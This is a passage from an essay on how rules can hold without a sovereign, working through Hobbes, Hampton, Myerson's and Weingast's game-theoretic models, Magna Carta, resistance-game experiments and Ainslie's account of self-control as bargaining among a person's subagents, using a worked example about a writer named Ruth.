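The philosopher Jean Hampton offered an answer in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). As Zenzinger explains in *Critical Notice*, a review of the book, Hampton argued that people caught in a prisoner's dilemma do not face another one when they try to escape it. Each would most like to be sovereign, but would rather have someone else as sovereign than no sovereign at all. Once most people support one candidate, nobody gains by holding out for another. They could settle on that candidate by voting repeatedly, with each voter switching his vote from himself to whoever looks likely to win.

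The sovereign then needs people to catch and punish offenders, which is dangerous work that everyone would prefer to leave to others. Hampton compares this to Hume's example of neighbours who want to drain a boggy meadow. In a simplified version, there are three neighbours and the job takes two. If neither of the others helps, a neighbour who digs wastes his effort. If both help, he would rather stay at home. If exactly one helps, his own work decides whether the meadow gets drained, and he may well prefer to dig. His best choice depends on what the others do, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma he would do better to break the deal whatever they did. Two neighbours can therefore drain the meadow without anyone forcing them.

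Zenzinger doubts that this rescues Hobbes's argument. Hampton explains the original conflict partly by short-sightedness. Some people don't realise that they will meet again, or don't care, and the prudent ones cannot tell whom to trust. But short-sighted people would not change their votes for a result several rounds later, and would have no reason to join a police force for the sake of future order. Prudent people could do both, but they could also keep the peace without a sovereign, so neither group both needs a sovereign and is able to create one.

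Zenzinger thinks a mixed population does not help Hobbes's argument much. If many people are prudent, they can recognise one another and cooperate in groups, which leaves less conflict for a sovereign to end. If only a few are prudent, they may be too weak to control the rest.

This dilemma is most serious when the enforcer's power consists of services that others must keep providing. When Ruth gives her brother the password on Sunday, the transfer is complete and doesn't depend on Work keeping a promise on Tuesday. A sovereign needs guards every day, so somebody has to keep honoring the agreement to provide them.

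### Power that rests on recognition

Hobbes knew that rulers depend on other people's obedience. In his chapter on the dissolution of states, he warns that a popular general can take over a country, as Julius Caesar did, once the army follows him instead of the lawful ruler. Hume went further in 1748 and argued that political power generally depends on shared recognition of who holds it, even when the ruler gained power by conquest.

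Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, turns Hume's point into a game. Two peasants arrive at the same ripe field. If one claims the harvest and the other gives way, the first gains and the second gets nothing. If both claim it, they fight and both lose. Suppose everyone recognises one person as ruler, and the ruler names one of the peasants. The other expects the named peasant to claim the harvest, so he does better by giving way. The ruler needs no soldiers for this, and he can charge the peasant he names almost the whole value of the harvest.

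A recognised arbiter could settle the dispute over Ruth's Wednesday evening by announcing who gets it. Once the arbiter names Company, Work can only waste the evening by insisting. But an announcement would not save the deal about late nights, because Work does better by breaking that deal even when it expects Health to keep it. That deal needs someone to impose a penalty for breaking it.

The ruler's guards could make his subjects obey, but nobody can force all the guards together to obey. Each guard obeys because he expects the others to, and because refusing alone would be dangerous. Enforcement among the guards was therefore distributed from the start. *Hobbes's social contract*, a chapter of Hampton's book, opens with Hume's example of two men who row a boat together without having promised each other anything. Each keeps rowing because the other does, and nobody has to force them.

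A sovereign assembly also depends on its members to accept majority votes, though no higher power compels them to. Hobbes writes that the rest may justly destroy anyone who refuses to accept the majority's choice of sovereign, which makes the members the enforcers of their first decision. He therefore relies on at least one rule that holds without a sovereign, so he cannot argue that no such rule is possible.

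Hobbes might still answer that rules of this kind are rare, and that people are most likely to sustain one if it only tells them whom to obey, since a single person is easy to recognise. That would be a practical argument for a sovereign, and its strength depends on what people can manage without one. *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) objects that people without a state never face one another alone, although Hobbes is often taken to suggest that they do. They already have local groups that help them get along with their neighbours, and a national government has to impose its authority on those groups.

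### What the sovereign can take

An enforcer raises the payoff of each of Ruth's subagents from 1 to 3. If it took 1.9 from each of them, they would keep 1.1, which is still more than they had without it. By Hobbes's argument, they should accept, because he writes that even the worst hardship under a government is barely noticeable beside the miseries of civil war.

Hobbes also thought that rulers had little reason to weaken their subjects, because a ruler's strength depends on theirs. This gives a ruler a reason not to ruin them, but he can take a great deal from them before they are ruined, and he may be able to do without some of them. Suppose Work became Ruth's sovereign, made Health leave the pool by nine, and kept working until two in the morning. Work would get 4 and Health would get 0, which is less than Health had before there was an enforcer.

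*Hampton's justificatory strategy* (2012) summarises Hampton's reading of Hobbes, in which subjects give up all their rights and are to the sovereign as slaves are to a master. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hobbes let subjects resist when their lives were in danger, and held that they no longer owed obedience to a ruler who could not protect them. If each subject judges when this has happened, politics again depends on the private judgment that Hobbes wanted to remove from it. Bishop Bramhall, a contemporary of Hobbes, called *Leviathan* a "Rebell's Catechism".

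### Why a ruler may want others to be able to remove him

Hobbes treats limits on a ruler as something subjects want and the ruler would be wise to refuse. Myerson's main result is that the ruler himself has a reason to want limits. To win power, he needs supporters who will fight for him now in return for rewards later. Once he has won, he is tempted to withhold the rewards. If nobody can punish him for doing so, potential supporters will expect it and refuse to fight.

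The model has a ruler who collects 90 a year. Challengers arrive once every five years on average, and each side in a battle relies on its captains. When both sides have the same number of captains, each wins half the time. A battle costs a captain 5, whether or not his side wins, and future income is discounted at 5% a year. If both sides have 30 captains, a captain will fight only if promised an income of at least 2.5 a year. Paying all 30 captains that amount costs the ruler 75 a year and leaves him 15.

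Myerson values the ruler's position by dividing his yearly income by the sum of the discount rate and the yearly rate at which he loses power. If the ruler pays his captains, he keeps 15 a year, faces 0.2 challenges a year and loses half of them, so his position is worth 15/(0.05 + 0.1), or 100. If he pays nobody, he keeps all 90 but falls to the next challenger, so his position is worth 90/(0.05 + 0.2), or 360. He would therefore rather cheat, and since the captains can work this out too, a ruler with only this much to lose could not recruit them.

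How much he has to lose depends on what his supporters can do:

| The ruler's supporters | What happens if he cheats one of them | Forces he can raise |
|---|---|---|
| Have no contact with one another | Only the cheated captain leaves | None, if rivals have more than about 12 captains |
| Meet and share complaints | All desert him at the next challenge | None, if rivals have more than about 16 |
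| Can also bring him down at once | He loses power immediately | 30, when rivals also have 30 |

A ruler in the first row can save money by dropping a few captains, since the others will not notice that their side has become smaller. In the second row his captains would notice, but he could still keep the full 90 a year until the next challenger came. In the third row cheating gets him nothing, so he prefers the 100 and the captains can believe his promise. Myerson uses the word "court" for the group through which captains can remove a ruler. He finds that rulers who compete for power do better with such a court, and that a ruler without one cannot raise any force against rivals who have one.

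The court also suggests a way out of Hobbes's regress. Its members can remove the ruler, but they don't make his decisions, so they are not a new sovereign. They also don't need a judge above them to make them protect one another, because each wants to keep his income and knows that a ruler who has cheated one captain may cheat the rest. They do have to act together, which is a separate problem.

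Myerson's court protects only its own members, so a ruler can cheat outsiders if the courtiers don't see this as a threat to themselves. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions in dictatorships restrain the leader only when they give other elites access to the state, which strengthens possible challengers. A council that meets regularly but lacks such access resembles the second row of the table at best.

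The model also assumes that every ruler eventually faces a challenge he cannot survive without willing help. Ivan the Terrible and Stalin terrorised their own courtiers, partly by spreading so much suspicion that no one could organise against them. Myerson treats such rulers as exceptions whose early supporters misjudged them. He may be right, but in that case supporters are protected only if they judge a leader correctly before he has power.

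### A ruling goal inside one agent

Hobbes compared the state with a single person. He called the sovereign the "public soul" and likened those who wanted several sovereigns to doctors who claimed that a man had three souls. He assumed that a healthy person has only one soul. If Ruth's choices result from a game between subagents, as Kavka proposed, we cannot assume this, so the unity of the person is no longer evidence that a state needs a single ruler.

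The internal counterpart of a sovereign would be a ruling goal, or an executive, that could suppress the other subagents at any time. In Ruth, it might be the goal of finishing the manuscript by May. It could stop Health's long mornings without bargaining, decide at once what to do on Wednesday evening, and change the plan as soon as the publisher moved the deadline. These are considerable advantages for an agent whose subagents would otherwise spend much of their time arguing.

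But this goal is very close to Work's, and an unrestrained executive with this goal could leave Health with 0. A more neutral executive, whose only aim was to keep the Sunday plan, would have no reason to do this, but it would need a source of power. Work controls the late nights, and an executive can stop Work only with help from another part of Ruth.

Myerson's argument applies if the ruling goal needs that help. Suppose it promises Health a month of long swims in June if Health accepts short ones until the book is done. By June the book is finished, and the goal has little reason to keep its promise. Health can rely on the promise only if it can punish the goal for breaking it, perhaps by refusing to get Ruth out of bed when the next contract begins. The goal therefore gains by leaving Health this power, because Health will then cooperate in April. A goal that already controlled every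 hour would not need Health's cooperation, so Myerson's model would give it no reason to accept any limit.

### The case against dividing power

Hobbes would reply that leaving Health this power invites the trouble he was trying to prevent. He describes a government in which an assembly controls taxes, one man commands the army, and laws require the consent of both and of a third party. He says such a government is really three factions. It sometimes fails to pass good laws, and more often it cannot raise the money it needs. He traces the civil wars of ancient Rome to the fact that neither the senate nor the people claimed all the power.

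Even a small limit can be harmful. The Athenians once made it a capital offence to propose renewing their war for the island of Salamis. Hobbes says Solon had to pretend to be mad to raise the subject, and thinks the Athenians would otherwise have had an enemy permanently at their gates. This is the same problem as with Ruth's lock, because the Athenians had removed an option that later turned out to be valuable.

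Myerson's model gives Hobbes some support. If the captains replace the ruler with a group that shares everything equally, each new member takes a full share, so the existing members prefer to keep the group small. With the same numbers as before, such groups settle at 18 captains, compared with 30 for a single leader and his court. A single leader can therefore maintain a larger force, but only because others can remove him.

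Hobbes's historical cases are weaker evidence. He lists divided governments that collapsed, but we can't know from that list how many survived or how often undivided governments collapsed. The Pomona lecturer thinks Hobbes would have expected the American division of powers to end in disaster. The lecturer adds that it has worked so far, but would not bet on it in the long run.

The regress argument also shows only that each dispute needs a final judge, while Hobbes needs the same judge to be final in every dispute. A court could have the last word on whether a law is valid, and a parliament on taxes. *Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* argues that systems like the American one may escape Hobbes's dilemma if definite rules govern them, but adds that the power to enforce has to go with the power to decide.

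Hobbes could still ask who decides whether a particular dispute is about taxes or about the validity of a law. Ruth's timetable raises the same question. It gives Company Wednesdays and Saturdays, which settles most weeks, but it doesn't cover a friend's birthday on a Thursday. Company will call going out that night an exception, while Work will consider it a breach. If neither can make the final decision, they need some other reason to accept an answer before the evening is over.

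## Limits that hold because those they protect act together

A rule can hold without a final judge if the people it protects punish whoever breaks it. Myerson's captains do this when they bring down a ruler who has cheated one of them. His model doesn't explain how they act at the same moment, though, and a captain who turned on the ruler alone could easily lose everything. The political scientist Barry Weingast built a theory of limited government around this difficulty in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). He treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens and argues that a democracy lasts only if its limits on officials are self-enforcing.

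### A ruler and two groups

Weingast's game has a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler moves first and can leave both groups alone, take property from both, or take it from only one. The groups then decide at the same time whether to resist. Resistance succeeds only if both groups resist, and a group that resists loses something whether or not it succeeds. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) sets out a version in which a ruler who takes from one group can also share the proceeds with the other.

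Suppose the groups are farmers and merchants, and each holds property worth 8. Resisting costs 1, and a successful seizure takes 3 from each group that the ruler targets. The table gives the farmers' payoff and then the merchants':

| | Ruler takes from both | Ruler takes from the farmers alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Both resist** | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |
| **Only the farmers resist** | 4, 5 | 4, 8 |
| **Only the merchants resist** | 5, 4 | 5, 7 |
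| **Neither resists** | 5, 5 | 5, 8 |

If the ruler takes from both groups, each does best by doing what the other does, so joint resistance and joint submission are both equilibria. Both groups prefer the 7 from joint resistance to the 5 from joint submission, but a group that expects the other to submit would lose another 1 by resisting alone.

If the ruler takes from the farmers alone, the merchants get 8 by standing aside and 7 by resisting, whatever the farmers do. The farmers expect the merchants to stand aside, so they submit and keep 5. A ruler is therefore safer robbing one group at a time, and safer still if he gives the merchants 1 of the 3 he takes, since they then get 9 for standing aside.

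The merchants may still join in if they expect to need the farmers later. Suppose standing aside once ends mutual defence for good. The ruler then takes from one group every year, choosing each equally often, so each group averages 6.5 a year. If the merchants join in instead, they get 7 this year, and both groups get 8 in every later year because the ruler expects joint resistance.

Let *d* be the value of a payoff next year as a fraction of the same payoff this year. All the later years together then count for *d* + *d*² + *d*³ and so on, which adds up to *d*/(1 − *d*). The merchants compare:

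- joining in: 7 + 8*d*/(1 − *d*)
- standing aside: 8 + 6.5*d*/(1 − *d*)

They lose 1 now by joining in and gain 1.5 in every later year, so joining is worthwhile if 1.5*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 1. Multiplying out gives 1.5*d* ≥ 1 − *d*, or *d* ≥ 0.4.

This result depends heavily on how often the merchants expect to be the victim. If they expect it in a fraction *v* of later years, they lose 3*v* a year when mutual defence ends, and joining in is worthwhile when *d* is at least 1/(1 + 3*v*). At one year in ten, *d* must be about 0.77 or more. If they never expect to be the victim, they have no reason to join in, however much they care about the future. A bribe also raises the threshold. If the bystander always gets 9 instead of 8, those who join in give up 2 now and gain only 1 a year, so *d* must be at least two thirds. In Weingast's own equilibrium the threat is harsher, because after one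 failure of mutual defence the ruler takes from both groups for ever. With these numbers each group would get 5 a year, and *d* would need to be only 0.25.

Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An economic analysis of Magna Carta*, mention a case in which the bystanders had little reason to help. In 1201 King John confirmed a charter that allowed the small Jewish community in England to own property and move freely. Edward I broke the charter in 1290 by expelling them all. Baronial interests had asked for the expulsion in exchange for consenting to a new tax.

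Patience makes mutual defence possible, but the groups must also expect it of each other. Yearly seizures from the farmers, with the merchants always standing aside, are an equilibrium at any value of *d*, just as permanent breach was for Work and Health.

### A line that everyone can see

The game so far assumes that both groups recognise a seizure when it happens, but real cases are less obvious. If the ruler raises a customs duty on both groups, some will call it theft and others an ordinary tax.

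Suppose the merchants think the duty is theft and put the chance that the farmers will resist at *r*. Resisting gives the merchants 7 if the farmers join them and 4 if not, an average of 4 + 3*r*, while submitting gives them 5. They should resist only if *r* is above one third. If each group thinks there is a one in four chance that the other will resist, both submit, even though both privately regard the duty as theft. Coordination is harder with more groups. If there are ten groups, all of them must resist to succeed, and each is 80% likely to resist independently of the others, the chance that the other nine will all join any one group is about 13%.

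A constitution can help by supplying a focal point, a conspicuous line or rule that separate parties can coordinate on without further agreement. If a well-known clause forbids new duties without parliament's consent, the merchants do not have to guess what the farmers think of a particular duty. They can check whether parliament consented, and they know the farmers can check too. The clause leaves the payoffs unchanged but changes what each group expects of the other, which can be enough to move them from submission to resistance.

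Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend this into an account of law in general. They imagine two buyers and a seller who meet repeatedly. The seller can cheat either buyer, and a buyer can punish the seller only by not buying for one period. Deterring the seller takes a boycott by both buyers. But the buyers disagree about what counts as cheating, and neither can observe the other's standard.

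The buyers need a person or body to classify the seller's acts as breaches or not, but it needs no power to punish. Each buyer will boycott on the other's behalf only if the classifications match his own view often enough to make the arrangement worthwhile, and only if he expects the other buyer to follow them too. Hadfield and Weingast derive from these two requirements features that legal philosophers have long associated with the rule of law. The rules must be public, clear and stable. They must be general enough for people to predict how they will apply to new cases, and the buyers must be able to present evidence when a new case arises. The rules must also protect every party whose help is needed for enforcement, but not necessarily everybody.

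This gives another answer to Hobbes, who argued that anyone able to judge and punish the sovereign must be the real sovereign. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the judge rules and the buyers punish. His rulings have force only because the buyers act on them, and they can stop if he starts to favour the seller. Ruth's brother could judge the dispute over the birthday on Thursday without holding any password. He would only have to say whether the evening counted as an exception. Work might accept an answer it disliked because it expected Health and Company to act on it, and because it would want the same support when Company broke a rule.

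Hadfield and Weingast cite ancient Athens, medieval Iceland and California during the gold rush as places that had a good deal of legal order without a centralised force to impose it. Iceland had an official called the Law Speaker, who could settle what the law was. These cases are good evidence that law can exist without a central enforcer, but weaker evidence that it arose the way the model describes. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge that they don't yet know how to build such an order where none exists.

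### Keeping the stakes low

A clear limit is of little use if a powerful group would rather see it broken. In *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, Mittal and Weingast (2013) ask what gives such groups a reason to maintain a constitution. Their starting point, which Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* calls the limit condition, is that a constitution must lower the stakes of politics by limiting what a government may legitimately do. Otherwise, citizens who fear for their property or safety will support action outside the constitution. In *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) apply this condition to both ordinary citizens and powerful elites, and pair it with the need for focal points.

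Suppose a group that loses an election can stage a coup to stop the winners from taking its property. The coup costs the group 2 and works half the time, so it is worthwhile if half of what the winners would take is more than 2. The group will stay loyal under a constitution that lets the winners take at most 3, but not under one that lets them take 6, even if it is equally law-abiding in both cases.

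Mittal and Weingast apply the theory to the early United States, where they think constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on the issue of slavery. *American Civil War Project*, a page on Weingast's research, says that slaveholders had relied on a "balance rule", which kept the numbers of free and slave states equal. After that rule failed, Lincoln's election threatened them with a large material loss, and eleven of the fifteen slaveholding states seceded. The Civil War removed the issue, and *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* says that a self-enforcing democracy re-emerged afterwards, though only for white men.

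This example also shows that the limit condition can provide stability without protecting everyone. The balance rule kept the peace by protecting slaveholders, who could break up the Union. Enslaved people suffered under this arrangement and had no comparable threat to make.

Rodriguez and Weingast (2025), in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, accept that a constitution that responds more readily to majorities is less stable, because it raises the stakes of losing. They conclude that believers in majority rule should welcome some limits on majorities, since a constitution that quickly fails does nobody any good. This partly answers Waldron, who asked why an old majority's rule should bind a new majority. Rodriguez and Weingast can reply that the rule keeps a powerful minority from overturning the constitution, whether or not the old majority was wiser. But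 that reason supports protecting only groups powerful enough to overturn it, and these are often not the groups that most need protection.

### Magna Carta as a test

In England, King John's charter of 1215 failed within about three months, but later versions lasted. This is close to a before-and-after comparison, and Leeson and Suarez use it to test three conditions for limits on a ruler to hold, drawn from Weingast and others. The limits must be clear and public, the agreement must benefit both the ruler and the citizens who bargained with him, and it must serve every group whose help a successful rebellion would need.

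The charter of 1215 was inclusive, with chapters for barons, clergy, knights and towns, and many protections that covered all free men. But it promised to abolish "evil customs" in the royal forests and to return property the king had taken "unjustly" without defining either term. Copies reached only a handful of communities, so most people knew little of what it said.

The charter also gave John almost no reason to keep it. The barons held London when he agreed to it, and one chapter set up a court of 25 barons, chosen by the barons, with power to seize his property if he broke his promises. A ruler compares keeping the rules with fighting, so strengthening mutual defence in this way can make war more likely. Suppose a king has an even chance of winning a war. Winning gives him unrestricted power, which is worth 10 to him, losing leaves him with 0, and the damage from fighting takes away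 1 either way. Fighting is then worth 4 on average. He will keep a charter that leaves him with 6 and go to war over one that leaves him with 2. By adding the court, the barons may have made the charter worse for John than war.

John died in 1216, leaving the throne to his nine-year-old son, Henry III. The reissues of 1216 and 1217 dropped the court of barons and the clauses on seized property. A separate Charter of the Forest set out the forest law in detail, and officials were told to have the charters read in full in the county courts. In 1225 Henry needed money for an army to defend his lands in France. The barons agreed to pay if he reissued the charter, so this time each side got something in return for what it gave up.

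Leeson and Suarez conclude that only the reissued charter met all three conditions. This fits the outcome well, but the king, the state of the war and the text all changed at about the same time. They doubt that the charter owed its survival to William Marshal, the nobleman who governed for the young King Henry, because the version he sealed removed the provisions most favourable to nobles. Henry may simply have been a weaker or more cautious king than his father, which is harder to rule out. The test also relies partly on hindsight, since John's decision to break the charter is some of the best evidence that it wasn't worth keeping.

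### Citizens or administrators

Administrative theories of the rule of law hold that administrators, rather than citizens, check rulers. *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* points out that many states have constitutional rules with no effect on how rulers behave, which is hard to explain if such rules coordinate citizens. It argues that rulers have kept within limits because they needed administrators to carry out their policies, and the administrators could refuse. If so, a written constitution may merely record a balance of power that already exists.

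Administrators have advantages as enforcers because there are fewer of them, many know one another, and a tax that no official will collect fails without anyone having to rebel. But they may be glad to collect an unjust tax if they can keep part of it. The paper therefore recommends that reformers give powerful administrators reasons to check one another as well as the ruler, and bring administrators' interests closer to everyone else's.

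The English case doesn't decide between the two views. Nobles and clergy helped govern the kingdom in these years and could also lead a rebellion, so John may have feared them in either capacity. Both views also face the same problem, because administrators who refuse an order one at a time are as exposed as citizens who resist one at a time. *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk 2019) describes a further difficulty for elites, who need to deter the state from abusing its power but rely on the same state to discipline defectors among themselves.

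### Resistance in the laboratory

In *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game*, Cason and Mui (2006) had participants play Weingast's game for money, with one as the ruler and two as citizens. The ruler got 6 and the citizens got 8 each if he left them alone. If he took from one citizen successfully, he got 8, the victim got 2, and the other citizen got 9. If both citizens resisted, he got nothing and they got 7 each. The instructions labelled the choices with letters and did not mention rulers or resistance.

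The experimenters ran 16 sessions with 144 students and shuffled the groups after each of 50 rounds, so nobody could build up a relationship. In half of the sessions, the two citizens could send each other non-binding messages about what they intended to do, which the ruler couldn't see. These messages should make no difference to purely selfish players, because the bystander does better by standing aside whatever anyone has said. But after the first 20 rounds, rulers took from at least one citizen 92.5% of the time without messages and 75.3% with them.

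Cason and Mui later ran 42 more sessions with 378 participants who stayed in the same group for longer. The table gives the share of rounds in which rulers took from somebody, again leaving out the first 20:

| Time spent in the same group | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% |
| A random number, eight on average | 87.9% | 53.2% |
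| Fifty rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% |

The third row is the hardest for Weingast's theory to explain. After each round the experimenter rolled an eight-sided die, and the group continued unless the die showed an eight. The chance of another round was 0.875, and with these payoffs mutual defence needs a chance of only 0.25. Without messages, rulers still took from somebody in almost nine rounds out of ten, not significantly less often than when strangers met once.

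Cason and Mui think the reason is that rulers can also use later rounds to their advantage. A ruler who sees a bystander help the victim can target the bystander next. In a selection of eight-round games, this happened in 8 of the 9 cases in which only the bystander had resisted in the first round, and in 10 of the 13 in which both citizens had. To check the explanation, they ran sessions in which the ruler couldn't tell which citizen had resisted before. Bystanders then resisted 30.2% of the time instead of 12.8%, and joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%.

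Messages helped mainly when they came from the bystander. Joint resistance followed in under 4% of cases when the bystander gave no sign of wanting to resist, but when both citizens said they would resist, it followed in 48% to 70%, depending on how long groups stayed together. Cason and Mui suggest that some bystanders dislike the ruler's actions enough to give up money to stop them, and that messages let victims find out whether they have such a partner. A later study, *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (2015), replaced each player with a small group and found the same rates of seizure and resistance.

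Students playing for perhaps $25 to $40 risked far less than a rebel does, and results varied widely between sessions, with seizure rates from 10% to 94% in the fifty-round games with messages. The experiments are still a reasonable warning against inferring too much from the value of *d*. Citizens can have plenty of reason to defend each other and still fail to do it, especially when the ruler can see who is willing.

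### Mutual defence among subagents

In Ruth, the ruler is whichever subagent is in control at the time, and it can take from the others. Work rules at midnight and Company rules at eight in the evening. This makes mutual defence harder to sustain, because a subagent that expects to be the victim on some days also expects to take from the others when it is in control.

In the earlier example, the breaker of a rule gained 1 and the victim lost 3. Suppose each subagent holds 8, and that without mutual defence each spends a third of its time as the breaker, a third as the victim and a third as a bystander. Each then averages (9 + 5 + 8)/3, or 7⅓. Mutual defence gives each only ⅔ a day more, so giving up 1 to join in is worthwhile when *d* is at least 0.6, rather than 0.4. Ruth's subagents have a reason to defend one another only because the victim of a breach loses more than the breaker gains.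 If the breaker gained the whole 3, the average would be 8, the same as with mutual defence, and no subagent would ever join in.

Health and Company must also really take turns needing help, because Company has no reason to help Health if Work's late nights always cut into Health's sleep and never into Company's evenings. Work could even win Company's support by leaving Wednesday and Saturday free while working until two on every other night. Health would do better to seek a partner that Work also harms, or to make sure that late nights harm Company too, perhaps by leaving Ruth too tired to go out.

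Comparable power matters for a similar reason. Suppose Company could stop Work without help, because friends would come to the door and take Ruth out, but Health needed help to stop it. Work would then take only from Health, and Company would never need Health's support. Mutual defence works best when no subagent can protect itself alone but each can help protect the others. For example, Health might refuse to get Ruth up in time for work, and Company might fill her afternoon with messages. Either sanction could be too small to deter Work by itself, but the two together could be enough.

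They must also agree on when to use these sanctions. Health and Company can both tell whether Ruth was still working after eleven, but they could disagree about whether she had worked "too late". Writers on self-control make a similar point about bright lines. Subagents in one person may find this easier than citizens do, because they share a memory and don't have to tell each other what happened. But the same memory could help Work. In the experiments, private messages and hidden identities protected the bystanders who were willing to resist. If Company decides on Tuesday night to back Health, Work may know at once and cancel Saturday.

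## Personal rules as self-control without an inner ruler

Ruth would need less help from Company if Work had its own reason to stop at eleven. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has developed the fullest account of how a person could acquire such a reason without an inner executive to impose it. He argues that a person treats each choice as a sign of what she will choose later, so if she gives in once, she can lose the benefits she expected from the whole resolution.

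*Sophisticated Bargaining among Internal Interests* (Ainslie, 2001) compares the will to stick to a diet with the "will" of nations not to use nuclear weapons. No world government enforces that restraint, but each nation has reason to fear that one use would lead to others. In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie and Monterosso begin with a Hobbesian state of nature inside one person, where any long-range plan soon loses to something more tempting. They add no sovereign, and argue that the mental functions that look like an executive keep their power only while they serve the interests they govern, much as a government depends on its parliament.

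### Why preferences reverse

The theory starts from the way people value delayed rewards. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, reviews evidence that people and animals discount them hyperbolically, according to the formula

V = A / (1 + *k*D)

Here V is the reward's present value, A is its value if received immediately, D is the delay, and *k* measures impatience. Unlike in the simple version used earlier, the value keeps falling as the delay grows, quickly at first and then more slowly.

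Suppose that working late is worth 6 to Ruth at the time, that a rested day is worth 10 a day later, and that *k* is 1 per day. At eleven on Sunday, working late on Tuesday is worth 6/3, or 2, and the rested day is worth 10/4, or 2.5, so she plans to stop. At eleven on Tuesday, working late is worth 6 and the rested day is worth 10/2, or 5, so she keeps working.

*Breakdown of Will*, Scott-Kakures's review of Ainslie's book of the same name, quotes one of Ainslie's demonstrations. When Ainslie asks a room of people to choose between $100 now and $200 in three years, more than half usually want the $100. When the choice is between $100 in six years and $200 in nine, almost everyone prefers the $200.

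### Choosing for a series of nights

Ruth's choice changes if she has to choose for several nights at once. The table shows what each policy is worth to her at eleven on the first night:

| Nights covered by one choice | Work late every night | Stop at eleven every night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.33 |
| 3 | 11 | 10.83 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 12.83 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 17.18 |

Working late is worth more only on the first night, when its reward is immediate. Stopping is worth more on each later night, and by the fourth night these advantages together outweigh that of working late on the first. This would not happen if Ruth halved a reward's value for every day of delay. Four late nights would then be worth 11.25 and four early ones 9.375, and working late would be worth more over any number of nights.

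But Ruth doesn't have to choose for all four nights at once. On Tuesday she would most like to work late that night and stop at eleven from Wednesday on, which is worth 13.83. On Wednesday she will want to put off stopping for another day, like Gold's smoker who always plans to quit the next day.

### How one lapse puts the series at stake

Ainslie answers that on Tuesday Ruth has to predict what she will do from Wednesday onwards, because she cannot simply decide it. Her best evidence is what she does that night.

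Suppose she thinks that her later nights will either all be early or all be late. Working late tonight gains her 1, the difference between 6 and 5, but it also makes her less confident that the later nights will be early. In a series of four nights, the three later ones are worth 7.83 to her now if they are early and 6.5 if they are late, so 1.33 is at stake. She does better to stop tonight if a late night would lower her confidence by at least 1/1.33, or 75 percentage points. In a longer series, a smaller drop is enough:

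| Length of the series | Value at stake on later nights | Drop in confidence that makes stopping worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nights | 1.33 | 75 points |
| 7 nights | 2.62 | 38 points |
| 14 nights | 4.67 | 21 points |
| 30 nights | 7.30 | 14 points |

A smoker who is trying to quit would have no reason to refuse a cigarette tonight if she could infer nothing from that choice about later ones. Ainslie and Monterosso illustrate this with an angel who tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does today. Refusing a cigarette now then seems pointless. If the angel instead says that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. She has reason to refuse it only while it is in doubt whether she will smoke in future. The example shows that a choice can matter as a precedent, but it doesn't show that people who refuse cigarettes usually think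 this way.

Ainslie describes the relation between present and later selves as a modified repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a later self cannot punish an earlier one. In *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, Ainslie (2003) illustrated this for a conference audience with an imaginary game show. Each person in turn could take a euro or have ten cents go to everyone present, herself included. Nobody played twice, so nobody could retaliate. A player who passed up the euro lost 90 cents, which she could recover only if her example led nine later players to pass it up too. When Ainslie and two colleagues tried the game for real money with a roomful of recovering addicts, social pressure influenced the players more than the rewards did.

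Confidence is probably easier to lose than to regain. In another experiment that Ainslie describes, people played a prisoner's dilemma on computers and received false reports of their partners' moves. The harm from reported breaches was larger and lasted longer than the benefit from reported cooperation. *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction* (Ainslie, 2013) also cites a study in which alcoholic volunteers drank either alcoholic punch or an indistinguishable placebo. Believing they had drunk alcohol made them crave it, but the alcohol itself did not. This fits the idea that a lapse does harm partly because of how the person interprets it.

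### Bright lines and exceptions

Ruth can use her choices as evidence only if she can tell whether she has kept her rule. If the rule is just not to work "too late", she can call half past eleven reasonable tonight and midnight reasonable on Thursday, and may never have to admit a lapse. A bright line such as eleven o'clock gives her successive selves a common standard for what counts as a violation, as a focal point does for citizens.

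Ainslie thinks this helps to explain why people find it easier to give up smoking than to diet. A smoker can draw the line at no cigarettes, but a dieter has to eat something and can always switch to another diet. He cites studies in which most smokers and about half of alcoholics quit for good, while only 5% of overweight dieters kept weight off long term. The figures are consistent with his argument but don't test it, since food and tobacco differ in many other ways.

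An exception does no harm if Ruth gets the 6 tonight and still expects early nights afterwards. Ainslie imagines an alcoholic who reasons that drinking on New Year's Eve need not affect the rest of the year. But the alcoholic could say the same about her birthday, someone else's birthday, and eventually Saturdays. Each exception is a precedent for others like it, so the safest exceptions are rare and can't be invented at will. Ruth is therefore safer making an exception for the night before a deadline, which comes once per book, than for nights when a chapter is going well, which could be any night.

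### Experiments with bundled choices

The psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001) tested the theory on students. They first used an auction to find the smallest immediate sum that each student preferred to a larger, later one. The students then faced the choice five times, about a week apart. One group chose again each time, and another made a single choice at the start for all five occasions. A third group could choose again each time but were told that their current choice best indicated how they would choose every time. Ainslie reports that many more students took the larger sums when they chose for all five occasions at once. The third group fell in between. An experiment with pizza slices produced the same pattern.

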